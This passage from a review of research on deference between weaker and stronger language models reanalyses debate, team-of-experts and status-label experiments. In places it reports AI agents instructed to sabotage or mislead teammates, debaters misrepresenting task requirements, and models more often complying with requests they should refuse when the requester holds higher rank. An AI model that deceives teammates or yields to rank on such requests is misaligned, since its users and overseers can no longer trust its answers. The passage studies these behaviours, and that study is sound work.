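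The 3.6% reported by Wu and colleagues is how often a model that began the round in a wrong majority corrected the error it shared with a teammate. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as a sign that models abandon correct judgments to join the majority, but the model's answer was already wrong in the cases Wu and colleagues counted.

The weaker model may have failed because it followed the majority, or because it couldn't solve the puzzle, in which case it would have stayed wrong even without teammates. It may even have deferred too little. Its team included a stronger model, GPT-5 nano, and whenever GPT-5 nano was the dissenter with the right answer, the weaker model would have done better to follow it. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

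Another result from Wu and colleagues seems to support the argument more directly. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the models' reasons, along with the correct solution, and had it rate how sound the reasons were. In the larger puzzles, teammates who were given highly rated reasons reached the right answer 80% of the time when the reasons came from GPT-5 mini, and 93% of the time when they came from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The proposed explanation is that weaker models can't assess the quality of what they receive from a strong model.

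However, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini did not give their reasons to the same models. Both gave them to Qwen Flash, but GPT-5 mini's other recipient was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1 mini's was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models in the experiment. The two percentages measure how often the recipients were right, so a more capable recipient raises the figure regardless of which model gives the reasons. That difference could explain the whole gap. A proper test would keep the recipients the same and change only the model giving the reasons. Until someone runs that test, the 80% and 93% are weak evidence that good reasons from a stronger model are harder to use.

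### Debates between strong and weak models

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates in teams of three made up of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, listed from most to least capable. They tested the teams on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GSM8K (mathematics problems). They compared a majority vote on the models' initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

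Debate often lowered the score. Two copies of Llama with one Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on MMLU, and one Llama with two copies of Mistral fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. More individual answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to give up a right answer when no teammate shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the models to maximize a payoff they would receive for each correct answer. The models gave up no fewer right answers, and in many cases gave up more, so telling a model to care about accuracy is evidently not enough to make it independent.

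Wynn and colleagues mainly conclude that weaker members make stronger ones perform worse. The question here is how a stronger partner affects a weaker model, which comparing teams with two copies of Llama but different third members can show. The table gives the change in each team's score after debate, in percentage points.

| Third member | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (weaker) | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
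| Llama 3.1 8B (equal) | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (stronger) | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |

For Llama, the results improve steadily as the partner gets stronger. Each score has a standard error of roughly 1 to 4 points, so no single score is strong evidence, but the order is the same on all three tasks. Teams with two copies of Mistral don't show this pattern. Their scores fell on every task with GPT-4o mini as the third member, and with a third Mistral they fell further on two tasks and rose on one. All these scores are team votes, so they don't show how much each model's own answers improved. They do suggest that debate itself caused much of the decline, since identical weak models also talked each other out of right answers.

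Debates that aim at agreement can help the weaker model while harming the stronger one. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's work and scored them with a measure that penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. GPT-4o mini scored 81.0 alone, and a 2026 version of Mistral Small scored 62.4. When the two debated until they agreed, the pair scored 76.9, which was better than Mistral Small alone but worse than GPT-4o mini alone. They found that in such debates a strong model often gave up its correct judgment to reach consensus.

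### The gains these experiments leave out

None of this establishes that a weaker model would do better without a supervisor, because a model that is easily persuaded is also easy to correct. The misleading peers in Ko's experiment argued for the wrong answer every time, so the experiment measures harmful revisions but not how many wrong answers the same model would correct after good advice.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the instructions matter more than the presence of a capable model. In their competitive debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince a judge, as in Ko's experiment, where some participants had to defend a wrong answer. The debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. When GPT-4o mini debated DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and also served as judge, the score was 24.9, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4o mini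 alone. When Chen and colleagues instead asked the same two models to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, the score was 82.1, about the same as GPT-4o mini's solo score. The cooperative version also checked quotations automatically and skipped the debate when the models already agreed, so the new instructions were not the only change. But even with the skipping rule added, competitive debate scored lower than the cooperative version for every pair of models.

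The logic puzzles had large gains as well as failures. The individual models' average accuracy rose from 35% to 77% after debate on the smallest puzzles, and from 23% to 45% on puzzles with eight players. The strongest member of a three-model team gives only a third of the answers, so at least some of the improvement on the smallest puzzles must have come from the other two. However, Wu and colleagues did not compare the teams with single models given equal computation, so extra reasoning may account for part of the gain.

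Going along with others is often right when they are honest. He et al. ran debates among three models from different developers on 1,754 questions, of which 686 ended in a two-to-one split. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits, about a quarter. A language model judge that read the debates and could overturn the vote reversed more correct results than incorrect ones. A weaker model that resisted every disagreement on principle would make a similar mistake.

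Ko and colleagues' experiment does not show the net effect of a stronger adviser, because every honest peer it gave the 7B representative was a copy of the representative. Averaged across MMLU-Pro subjects, the 7B model scored 39.1% alone and the 14B model scored 46.4%. One misleading 14B peer reduced the representative's accuracy by 1.5 points, whereas complete deference to an honest 14B peer would have raised it by about 7 points. A condition with honest larger peers would show how much of that gain the representative obtains.

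## The view that weaker models defer too little to stronger ones

When a weaker model disagrees with a stronger one, it can keep its own answer, adopt the stronger model's, or compromise. On this view, weaker models compromise too often. If the stronger model is usually right, a compromise discards some of the correct information in the stronger model's answer, and deferring more would raise the weaker model's score.

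Philosophers of authority have made a similar argument. The preemption thesis, associated with Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, holds that when a layperson recognizes a genuine expert, the expert's judgment should replace the layperson's. If the expert already knows everything the layperson knows, averaging their opinions doesn't improve on the expert's. The argument is weaker when the layperson knows something the expert doesn't, as when an executor has read a file that its advisor hasn't.

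An invented example shows how averaging loses information. Three models rank five items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon, and the correct order is oxygen, water, map, food, matches. A ranking's error is the total number of places by which its items are out of position. The strong model swaps water and map, for an error of 2. Both weak models put matches first, even though matches won't burn without air. One then lists oxygen, water, food and map, for an error of 8, and the other lists map, oxygen, food and water, for an error of 10.

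Averaging each item's three positions gives oxygen 2.0, matches 2.3, map 3.0, water 3.7 and food 4.0. Ranking the items by these averages gives an error of 6, which is lower than either weak model's but three times the strong model's.

The loss depends on the weak models making the same mistake. If one had ranked the items water, food, oxygen, matches, map (error 8) and the other map, oxygen, water, matches, food (error 6), averaging them with the same strong ranking would have produced the correct order. Deferring is therefore better when the strong model is much more accurate or the weak models make similar errors.

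### Teams with one informed member

The main evidence for this view comes from *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of four models discussed a problem for four rounds. Each model answered alone before the discussion and again after it, and a majority vote over the final answers decided the team's answer. No model had authority over the others. For the ranking tasks, the teams were four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o mini, or two of each, all small models from 2024.

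The tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Lost at Sea is a similar ranking task set after a yacht fire. Experts at NASA and the US Coast Guard supplied the reference rankings. In Student Body President (SBP), the team ranks four candidates. The facts every member knows lead to the wrong order, and the team can work out the right one only with additional hidden facts.

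Pappu and colleagues made one team member the expert by giving it the reference explanation of each item's usefulness, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. The expert was therefore much better informed than a teammate running on the same model, but no more capable. The table gives average ranking errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
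|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The teams did much worse than their own expert, even when they knew which member was the expert. Averaged over the runs, teams that knew their expert had 82% more error than the expert on the moon task, 59% more on the sea task and 74% more on SBP. In earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

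The teams of four experts were a control to check whether discussion itself makes good rankings worse. They did about as well as one expert alone. The control is useful but weak, because four models with the same information had little to disagree about.

### Identifying the expert and using the expert

A team can do worse than its best member because it doesn't know which member is best, or because it knows but doesn't follow that member. Pappu and colleagues separate the two by comparing the columns of the table. The improvement from naming the expert measures how much performance the team loses by failing to identify the expert. The remaining gap between the team and the expert measures the loss from failing to use the expert once identified.

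On the moon task, naming the expert did not reduce the shortfall of about 10 points. On the sea task, it removed about 1 of the 10 points. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise, not identifying it. The SBP result fits this conclusion less well, since naming the expert removed more than 40% of the shortfall there.

In the named-expert condition, the instructions for the moon and sea tasks not only identified the expert but also told every member to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging. An automated search for stronger wording on the moon task then produced instructions that described exact copying of the expert as the safest strategy. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

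Pappu and colleagues read this as a sign that the problem lies in team discussion rather than in the wording of the instructions. But the new wording removed two thirds of the shortfall. This result is also the most direct evidence that more deference would help, because the error fell when the experimenters told the team more strongly to defer.

In another version, each member held a quarter of the expert information, and the teams did worse than a single model that had all of it. No team included such a model, so the shortfall can't be a failure to defer to a better member.

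### Teams of models that differ in ability

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams whose members really differed in ability, using 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, SimpleQA has short factual questions, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many fields, and MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems. The team for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, was GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column is the share of questions that at least one member got right alone.

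| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best member alone | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The study's abstract, from February 2026, reports team losses of up to 37.6%, and a revised version gives a range of 6.3% to 41.1%. These percentages compare the team with the last column, which a team could reach only by picking out a correct member on every question. Teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored within 2 points of their best member on four benchmarks, which is within chance variation on 100 questions. They did substantially worse only on MATH-500, by 10.5 points.

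The results on Humanity's Last Exam are evidence of considerable deference. The three weaker members scored between 12.5% and 15% alone, and a vote without discussion scored 14%. After discussion the team scored 28%, close to GPT-5's 29%, although nobody had told the team that GPT-5 was its strongest member. Because every member had an equal vote, the weaker ones must have changed many of their answers, most plausibly to GPT-5's.

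The finding about identification also reversed on three of the five benchmarks, where teams lost more points because they didn't know whom to follow than because they failed to follow. Naming the expert recovered 7 of the 12.8 points missing on GPQA Diamond, 9 of 11.3 on SimpleQA and 12 of 16 on MATH-500. Teams that were told who the expert was beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but they had help that no real team would have, because the experimenters used the answer key to name a member with the right answer to each question whenever there was one.

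Outside such an experiment, the best member can be hard to pick. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite discuss four kinds of judgment until they agreed. In three of the four, one model alone was more accurate than the group's consensus. That model was Gemini for estimating the number of disks in a jar and forecasting World Cup results, and Claude for reviewing research papers. On the fourth, detecting sabotage by an AI agent, Gemini was the least accurate of the three models, so a group that had learned to defer to it on the disk task would have followed the wrong member.

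A mixed team can also fall short for reasons other than poor use of expertise. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of two different models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the teams scored below their better model in six of eight comparisons. On hard MMLU questions, one team scored 14.0 points lower after debate, but it also scored 10.8 points lower when its members revised their answers in isolation. Most of that loss can therefore be explained without any exchange of opinions.

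Models also resist feedback when one corrects another, an arrangement closer to ordinary supervision than a team of equals. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to incorporate external feedback fully. It ruled out model confidence, familiarity with the data and reasoning complexity as explanations, but did not find the cause.

### Compromise and deference in the conversations

To find out why teams fell short of a named expert, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label turns in about 30 conversations per ranking task. It labeled only turns after the expert had been named that dealt with a disagreement between the expert and another member. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

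A non-expert's turn could count as *epistemic deference* (adopting the expert's ranking because of the expert's standing) or *integrative compromise* (proposing a position between the expert's and the non-expert's). In one moon conversation, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another member called the points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. An expert's turn could count as *strategic persistence* (keeping its ranking) or *epistemic flexibility* (changing its ranking to accommodate the others).

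The table shows how the number of such turns in a conversation correlated with the team's shortfall. A positive correlation means that conversations with more of these turns tended to end further from the expert's score.

| Behavior | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert compromises | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
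| Expert persists | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert is flexible | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The results on the moon task and SBP fit the argument, although the −0.27 for persistent experts could be chance. None of the correlations on the sea task is distinguishable from zero, even though the sea teams fell about as far short of their expert as the moon teams did.

These correlations can't show that compromise causes poor results. Teams whose members disagreed more at the start would have had more to compromise about and further to go to reach the expert's ranking. The conversations also came from three different mixes of models. If Haiku, say, both compromised more and ranked items worse than GPT-4o mini, compromise and poor rankings would be correlated even if compromise didn't harm any team. The experiment with the instruction to copy the expert avoids both problems, and it also suggests that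 compromise hurts performance.

The shortfall also grew as teams went from two to four to eight members, on all three ranking tasks and whether or not the team knew who its expert was. Averaging would produce this pattern, since one expert's share of the opinions falls from a half to an eighth. The pattern also suggests that the loss should be smallest for an executor with a single advisor.

### The cost of deferring more

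Compromise also limits the harm a bad member can do. Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, while nobody had expert information. The team's error rose only slightly on the moon and sea tasks, much as a lone misleading peer had little effect in Ko and colleagues' experiment. Pappu and colleagues suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's opinion as it does an expert's. They ran each condition only three times and did not test a saboteur whom the team believed to be the expert.

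On the moon task, a team that copied its named expert would have an error of about 15 if the expert was genuine and 112 if the expert was a saboteur who reversed the 15-item ranking. If a team that compromised had an error near 25 either way, a rough calculation suggests that copying would be better on average as long as fewer than about 11% of named experts were saboteurs. Ordinary supervisors make much milder mistakes than reversing a ranking, so they could be wrong far more often before compromise became the better policy.

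### Using a strong member without copying it

Some teams benefit from a strong model without asking the others to defer to it. In *AgentFugue* (2026), models of different strengths shared their findings through a common hub while working on long tasks. The weaker models gained more than 10 points, and the strongest gained a few. Teams can also avoid averaging their members' answers by having a judge select one. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), replacing one of a team's strong models with the weaker Haiku did not lower the quality of the selected answer and appeared to raise it, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

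Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* that teams of models scored higher than they would have by always deferring to their strongest member. Their team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 used 15 practice problems to develop ways of working together, such as checking one another's reasoning step by step. The team averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for its strongest member and 58.7% for a single model that followed the same procedures on a similar budget.

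Even always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have scored only 59.0%, so the team sometimes solved problems that no member had solved alone. In one case, all three began with wrong answers, but o3-mini had the right method, DeepSeek corrected its counting, and Claude checked the result.

The advantage nearly disappeared on questions of knowledge and logic, where a different team scored 72.8% and a single model following the same procedures 72.1%. Across eight benchmarks, teams improved most over their strongest member where outside judges could most reliably tell correct from incorrect reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). Deferring to the stronger model is thus most attractive on questions where the weaker model would not recognize a correct argument.

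## Whether weaker models respond to ability, to status or to wording

When a weaker model can't tell whether an argument is correct, how much it defers to the source might depend on signs of real ability, on status (a title, a credential, membership of a group), or on wording, such as an instruction about whose judgment takes precedence. Whether deference helps depends partly on which of these the model responds to.

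When a weaker model and its partner disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on 100 such questions, and the weaker model switches to its partner's answer 60% of the time, regardless of which is right. If the partner is right on 70 of the questions, the weaker model corrects 42 answers and spoils 18, a net gain of 24. If the partner is right on only 40, the weaker model corrects 24 and spoils 36, a net loss of 12. A model that recognized ability would switch often for the first partner and rarely for the second, whereas a model that responded to titles would switch most for the partner with the more impressive title and gain only if that partner happened to be better.

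A developer can make the results of deferring to titles depend much less on luck by giving the title only to the stronger model. Deference to titles then works about as well as deference to ability, until the supervisor is given a task it is worse at, as happened to the best disk estimator in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiment.

### An experiment on rank, adapted from sociology

Sociologists developed expectation states theory to explain why some members of a small group quickly gain more influence than others. According to the theory, members form expectations about how well each person will do the task, partly from characteristics such as rank or gender that may be irrelevant to the task. The people they expect to do well get more chances to speak and more influence over decisions.

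In a 1972 experiment, Joseph Berger and colleagues led Air Force enlisted personnel to believe that they and an unseen partner held different ranks. Each participant judged whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, saw the partner's choice, and chose again. Rank affected how often people kept their first choice, even though it doesn't indicate how well someone sees.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted this procedure for pairs of OpenAI models. Both models in a pair read the same movie review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then received both roles and both ratings, and could revise its own rating. In some pairs, one model was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee". Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating.

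Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, and others combined it with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model deferred, with about 500 trials per row.

| First model and second model | Labels | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | Senior, junior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | Equal | 42.5 | 44.1 |
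| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8 | 75.4 |

Compared with equal labels, the senior label lowered deference by 18 percentage points and the junior label raised it by 15. Both models were identical, so ability can't explain the difference.

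GPT-3.5-turbo deferred 74% to 78% of the time, regardless of its label. Barkett concludes that differences in ability matter more than status, and suggests that the weaker model treats disagreement from a stronger one as evidence that its own answer is wrong.

GPT-4.1-nano's behavior makes this hard to accept. With equal labels, it deferred to its weaker partner almost as often (75.7%) as the weaker partner deferred to it (77.9%). It also deferred much more to GPT-3.5-turbo than to a copy of itself, whereas a model that recognized ability would do the opposite. The models also had little basis for judging ability, since each saw only a single number from its partner.

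The way Barkett measured deference may explain the high rates in mixed pairs. A model can move towards its partner's rating only if their first ratings differ, and copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. Mixed pairs would then have more opportunities to defer, and both models' rates would rise together, as they did. GPT-3.5-turbo may also defer heavily to any partner. Pairing it with another copy of itself would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include that pair.

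In the mixed pairs, labeling the stronger model as senior cut its deference from 75.7% to 37.1% but did not make the weaker model more compliant. No other label made a large difference. A title could therefore make a supervisor less willing to revise its view when the weaker model has evidence that the supervisor lacks.

Wording mattered more than credentials. In a pilot, Barkett described one of two identical models as better qualified, with details such as a PhD and years of experience. The gap in deference was only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett rewrote the descriptions to assign explicit ranks and state whose judgment took precedence. Barkett suggests that the models were following an instruction about how to weigh two sources. If so, the junior model was obeying the developer, and its deference is weak evidence of what it would infer from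 a partner's status.

The experiment measures agreement, not accuracy. Moves from 0.80 to 0.82 and from 0.80 to 0.20 both count as deference. Moving towards another rating can reduce error even when the other rater is worse, because the two raters' mistakes partly cancel out. So the 78% figure could reflect a model's ratings getting better or getting worse.

### Influence between larger and smaller models

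Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open-weight models: a small and a large version each of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The models classified short texts as positive or negative, answered yes-or-no commonsense questions, and judged whether remarks were sarcastic or literal, giving a short explanation with each answer. A "listener" model then saw its own first answer beside a peer's opposing answer and explanation, and answered again.

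Laustsen and colleagues ran every question ten times because a model's answer can vary between runs. Suppose a listener calls a remark literal in all ten runs when it answers alone, but sarcastic in seven of ten after reading a peer that calls it sarcastic. The probability of the peer's answer rises from 0 to 0.7. The influence score averages such shifts, so 0 means that the peer had no effect and 1 means that the listener always switched. A separate score covers shifts away from the peer's answer.

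Most influence scores were above 0.5. Larger models had more influence on average, but mainly because of pairs in which a model was matched with a copy of itself. A model can disagree with its copy only on questions where its own answers vary between runs, so those pairs don't measure persuasion across a difference in ability. When large and small models from the same family were paired, size gave no systematic advantage. Small Gemma and Llama models influenced the larger ones at least as much as the larger ones influenced them. Small Qwen models had little influence on large ones.

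This appears to conflict with Ko and colleagues' finding that larger misleading peers did more damage. But the peers in Ko's study were told to persuade, while those in Laustsen's only explained their answers. A larger model may be better at arguing for an assigned conclusion without being more persuasive in ordinary use.

How far a model was swayed depended more on which model was listening than on which peer it heard from. Among the four largest models, average susceptibility to influence had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness. Gemma 27B was the most easily influenced, with average scores between 0.78 and 0.89 depending on the task, while GPT-OSS 20B scored only 0.28 on sarcasm. If listeners closely tracked their peers' ability, more of the variation should come from the peers. The narrow spread in persuasiveness is only modest evidence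 that listeners ignore ability, however, because these four peers may not have differed much in ability.

Consistency alone didn't keep a model from being influenced either. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten runs on nearly every sarcasm question, yet its average influence score on that task was 0.89. A developer who picks an executor for its stable answers may get one that changes them after a single message.

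Laustsen and colleagues then tested whether a listener responds to an answer's content or its source. They swapped the two models' answers and explanations, presenting Llama 70B's as GPT-OSS 20B's own and GPT-OSS 20B's as the peer's. The peer's influence on GPT-OSS 20B rose from 0.11 to 0.39. With Llama 70B as the listener, the same swap lowered the peer's influence from 0.58 to 0.43. Both models gave more weight to what GPT-OSS 20B had written, whether it was presented as their own answer or the peer's.

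The content therefore mattered, but the quality of the reasoning may not have. GPT-OSS 20B's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama 70B's only 7, and many of Llama's just asserted an answer, so the swap does not separate the effect of better reasons from that of longer ones. It still shows that a model with fewer parameters can write explanations that are more persuasive to both models.

Small changes to the prompt could also matter more than the choice of peer. When Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen 72B's own first answer from the prompt, Llama 70B's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. The same change left Qwen's influence on Llama at 0.53. Whether a weaker model seems independent may depend on whether the developer includes its earlier answer in the prompt.

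The experiment mainly measured influence, but it also compared standard classification scores before and after contact. Small listeners gained more from large peers than large listeners gained from small ones. Contact helped most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally lowered scores on sentiment, the easiest. The small models did not need to recognize ability to benefit, because a listener that yields equally to everyone still gains more from a peer that is right more often, as in the example of the 100 disagreements.

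All seven models were compressed, and the listener gave its second answer without explaining it. A larger commercial model that reasons before answering could behave differently.

### Experts, friends and other models

The effect of an answer's label is easier to isolate when the answer itself carries no information. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions, adding a sentence to each that said a number of friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time whatever the label, so no source deserved more trust than another.

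The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had all supported it.

| Task | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS (moral judgment) | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The expert label raised the rate by 20 to 25 points. The friend label had about the same effect as the language-model label. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, because the models missed 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions without outside answers. Answers attributed to nine language models therefore added only about 5 points to the error rate on that task, while answers attributed to nine experts added about 25.

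Bajaj and Tiganj also set one human against one language model. Between 81% and 95% of the changed answers moved towards the human when the human was an expert, depending on the task, compared with 28% to 40% when the human was a friend. However, at most 13% of answers changed on any task.

An executor may therefore give the same advice different weight depending on whether the developer's prompt attributes it to an expert or to another model. The experiment doesn't show how an executor would respond to a label such as "a more capable model", which would be true of most advisors. The executor might treat that label as a kind of expertise.

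Even a meaningless group label can change how often a model adopts its peers' answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, on tasks ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to answering difficult exam questions. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3% of trials. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to Group Blue, the rate was 16.4% if the peers were also in Group Blue and 4.2% if they were in Group Green.

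Labels for model families had a similar effect. With labels, wrong answers from GPT models persuaded models from other families in 6.9% of trials, about half the rate without labels. The rate for peers from a model's own family was 16.4%, but the increase over the unlabeled rate could be due to chance. If this result carries over to pairs of models from different families, such as GitHub's Rubber Duck, naming the advisor's family in the prompt might make the other model less likely to follow its advice.

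Soffer's models followed a wrong majority in 17.4% of trials when the peers were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were human participants. This response to human peers differs from the one in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, but the two results are compatible. Soffer's human participants had no credentials, much like Bajaj and Tiganj's friends, and in both experiments models gave ordinary people no more weight than other AI systems. Models gave people more weight than AI systems only when the people were labelled as experts.

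Soffer and colleagues also varied whether peers were described as "safety-aligned". A wrong majority with this credential persuaded the models in 19.6% of trials, compared with 6.2% without it. Being safety-aligned is weak evidence of whether a peer can answer a physics question, so the difference is hard to justify as a response to ability.

The models were no better justified in resisting a majority from another group. They had not found the majority's mistake, and the same distrust could have led them to reject a correct majority.

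Step-by-step reasoning before answering reduced the rate without labels from 13.3% to 6.7% and nearly eliminated the effects of group membership. Joswin (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, examined a model's internal processing and reports that high-status cues overwrote representations of the right answer in particular layers, and that step-by-step reasoning partly reversed this. Joswin calls the process "knowledge erasure", but the partial reversal means the answer was not entirely erased.

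Soffer's results provide less evidence about model size. Llama 3.2 3B followed the unlabeled wrong majority in 40.8% of trials, while none of the other 11 models exceeded 16.9%. One very compliant small model does not establish a trend, though Soffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models conformed less.

### Rank and conformity in conversation

Labels had smaller effects when models exchanged arguments over several turns. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) assigned models roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. One character tried to persuade the other about a subject such as health or finance, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt succeeded. The table gives the success rate in percent when the persuader held the lower or higher rank.

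| Model | Lower-ranked persuader | Higher-ranked persuader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 5.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 2.5 |

Higher rank helped with every model, but by only 2 to 6 points. The differences were largest for the three smaller models, which suggests that more capable models respond less to rank. Six models are too few to establish this, and a second test did not show the same pattern. In that test, one character asked the other for something it should refuse. Higher rank raised compliance by 2.0 to 3.7 points, and GPT-4.1 had the largest increase.

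Lower-ranked characters still succeeded in 16% to 25% of conversations. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, the computational linguist Mario Giulianelli notes that people of lower status sometimes gain influence by mirroring the other person's wording. He suggests studying whether AI agents can do the same. If they can, a model's wording could affect how persuasive it is even without higher rank or greater ability.

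*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found no clear relation between conformity and either capability or authority. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office, which 16 of the agents were instructed to oppose privately. The conformity rate, the share of those 16 that failed to oppose the policy in public, ranged from 64% for GPT-4o mini, the least capable of the eight models tested, to 94% for Kimi K2.7. The correlation between capability and conformity was 0.07.

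With only eight models, a correlation that low is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. It mainly shows that capability poorly predicts how any particular model will behave. YS also varied who supported the policy, from a few people who mentioned it casually to a chief executive or government that had ordered it. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% and was highest with the weakest form of support.

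The agents had a goal of fitting in, and a keyword program counted neutral statements as conformity, so an agent could count as conforming without having changed its view. These rates also don't measure deference on questions with right answers. Rates were still between 52% and 92% after the instructions that encouraged conformity were removed, so the wording of the prompt explains only part of the behavior.

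### Why the experiments disagree

Labels may matter more when models have little else to go on, which would explain some of the disagreement. Labels had their largest effects when models saw only an answer or number, producing a 35-point gap between Barkett's identical models and differences of 20 to 25 points in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment. In Vijjini and colleagues' conversations, where the models could respond to arguments, rank changed persuasion by at most 6.4 points. None of these experiments varied both the label and the amount of argument, though, so differences in the tasks could also explain the pattern.

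Studies also measure yielding differently. It can mean a rating that moves by 0.02, a complete change of answer, a judge's opinion that someone was persuaded, or a polite silence in a meeting. Barkett's scale makes small adjustments look like frequent deference, while Soffer and colleagues count only the adoption of a specific wrong answer. The rates in the two experiments, 78% and 13%, therefore don't show that one group of models was six times as compliant as the other.

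"Ability" also has several meanings. Barkett compared two generations of OpenAI models, Laustsen and colleagues compared models with different numbers of parameters, and YS used general capability. Whether a weaker model should defer depends on how often its partner is right on the questions where they disagree. A larger or newer model can have little advantage on those questions, particularly in a task as subjective as rating a movie review.

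The evidence that labels and wording affect deference is stronger than the evidence that weaker models recognize ability, because experimenters can change a label while keeping the answer the same. Changing the partner usually also changes the answers, the explanations and the number of disagreements. Developers control the wording too, and Anthropic suggests telling the executor to give its advisor's guidance serious weight. That instruction resembles the explicit wording that worked for Barkett, so an executor that follows its advisor may be responding to the instruction as much as to the quality of the advice.

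## Whether a weaker model can tell a good correction from a bad one

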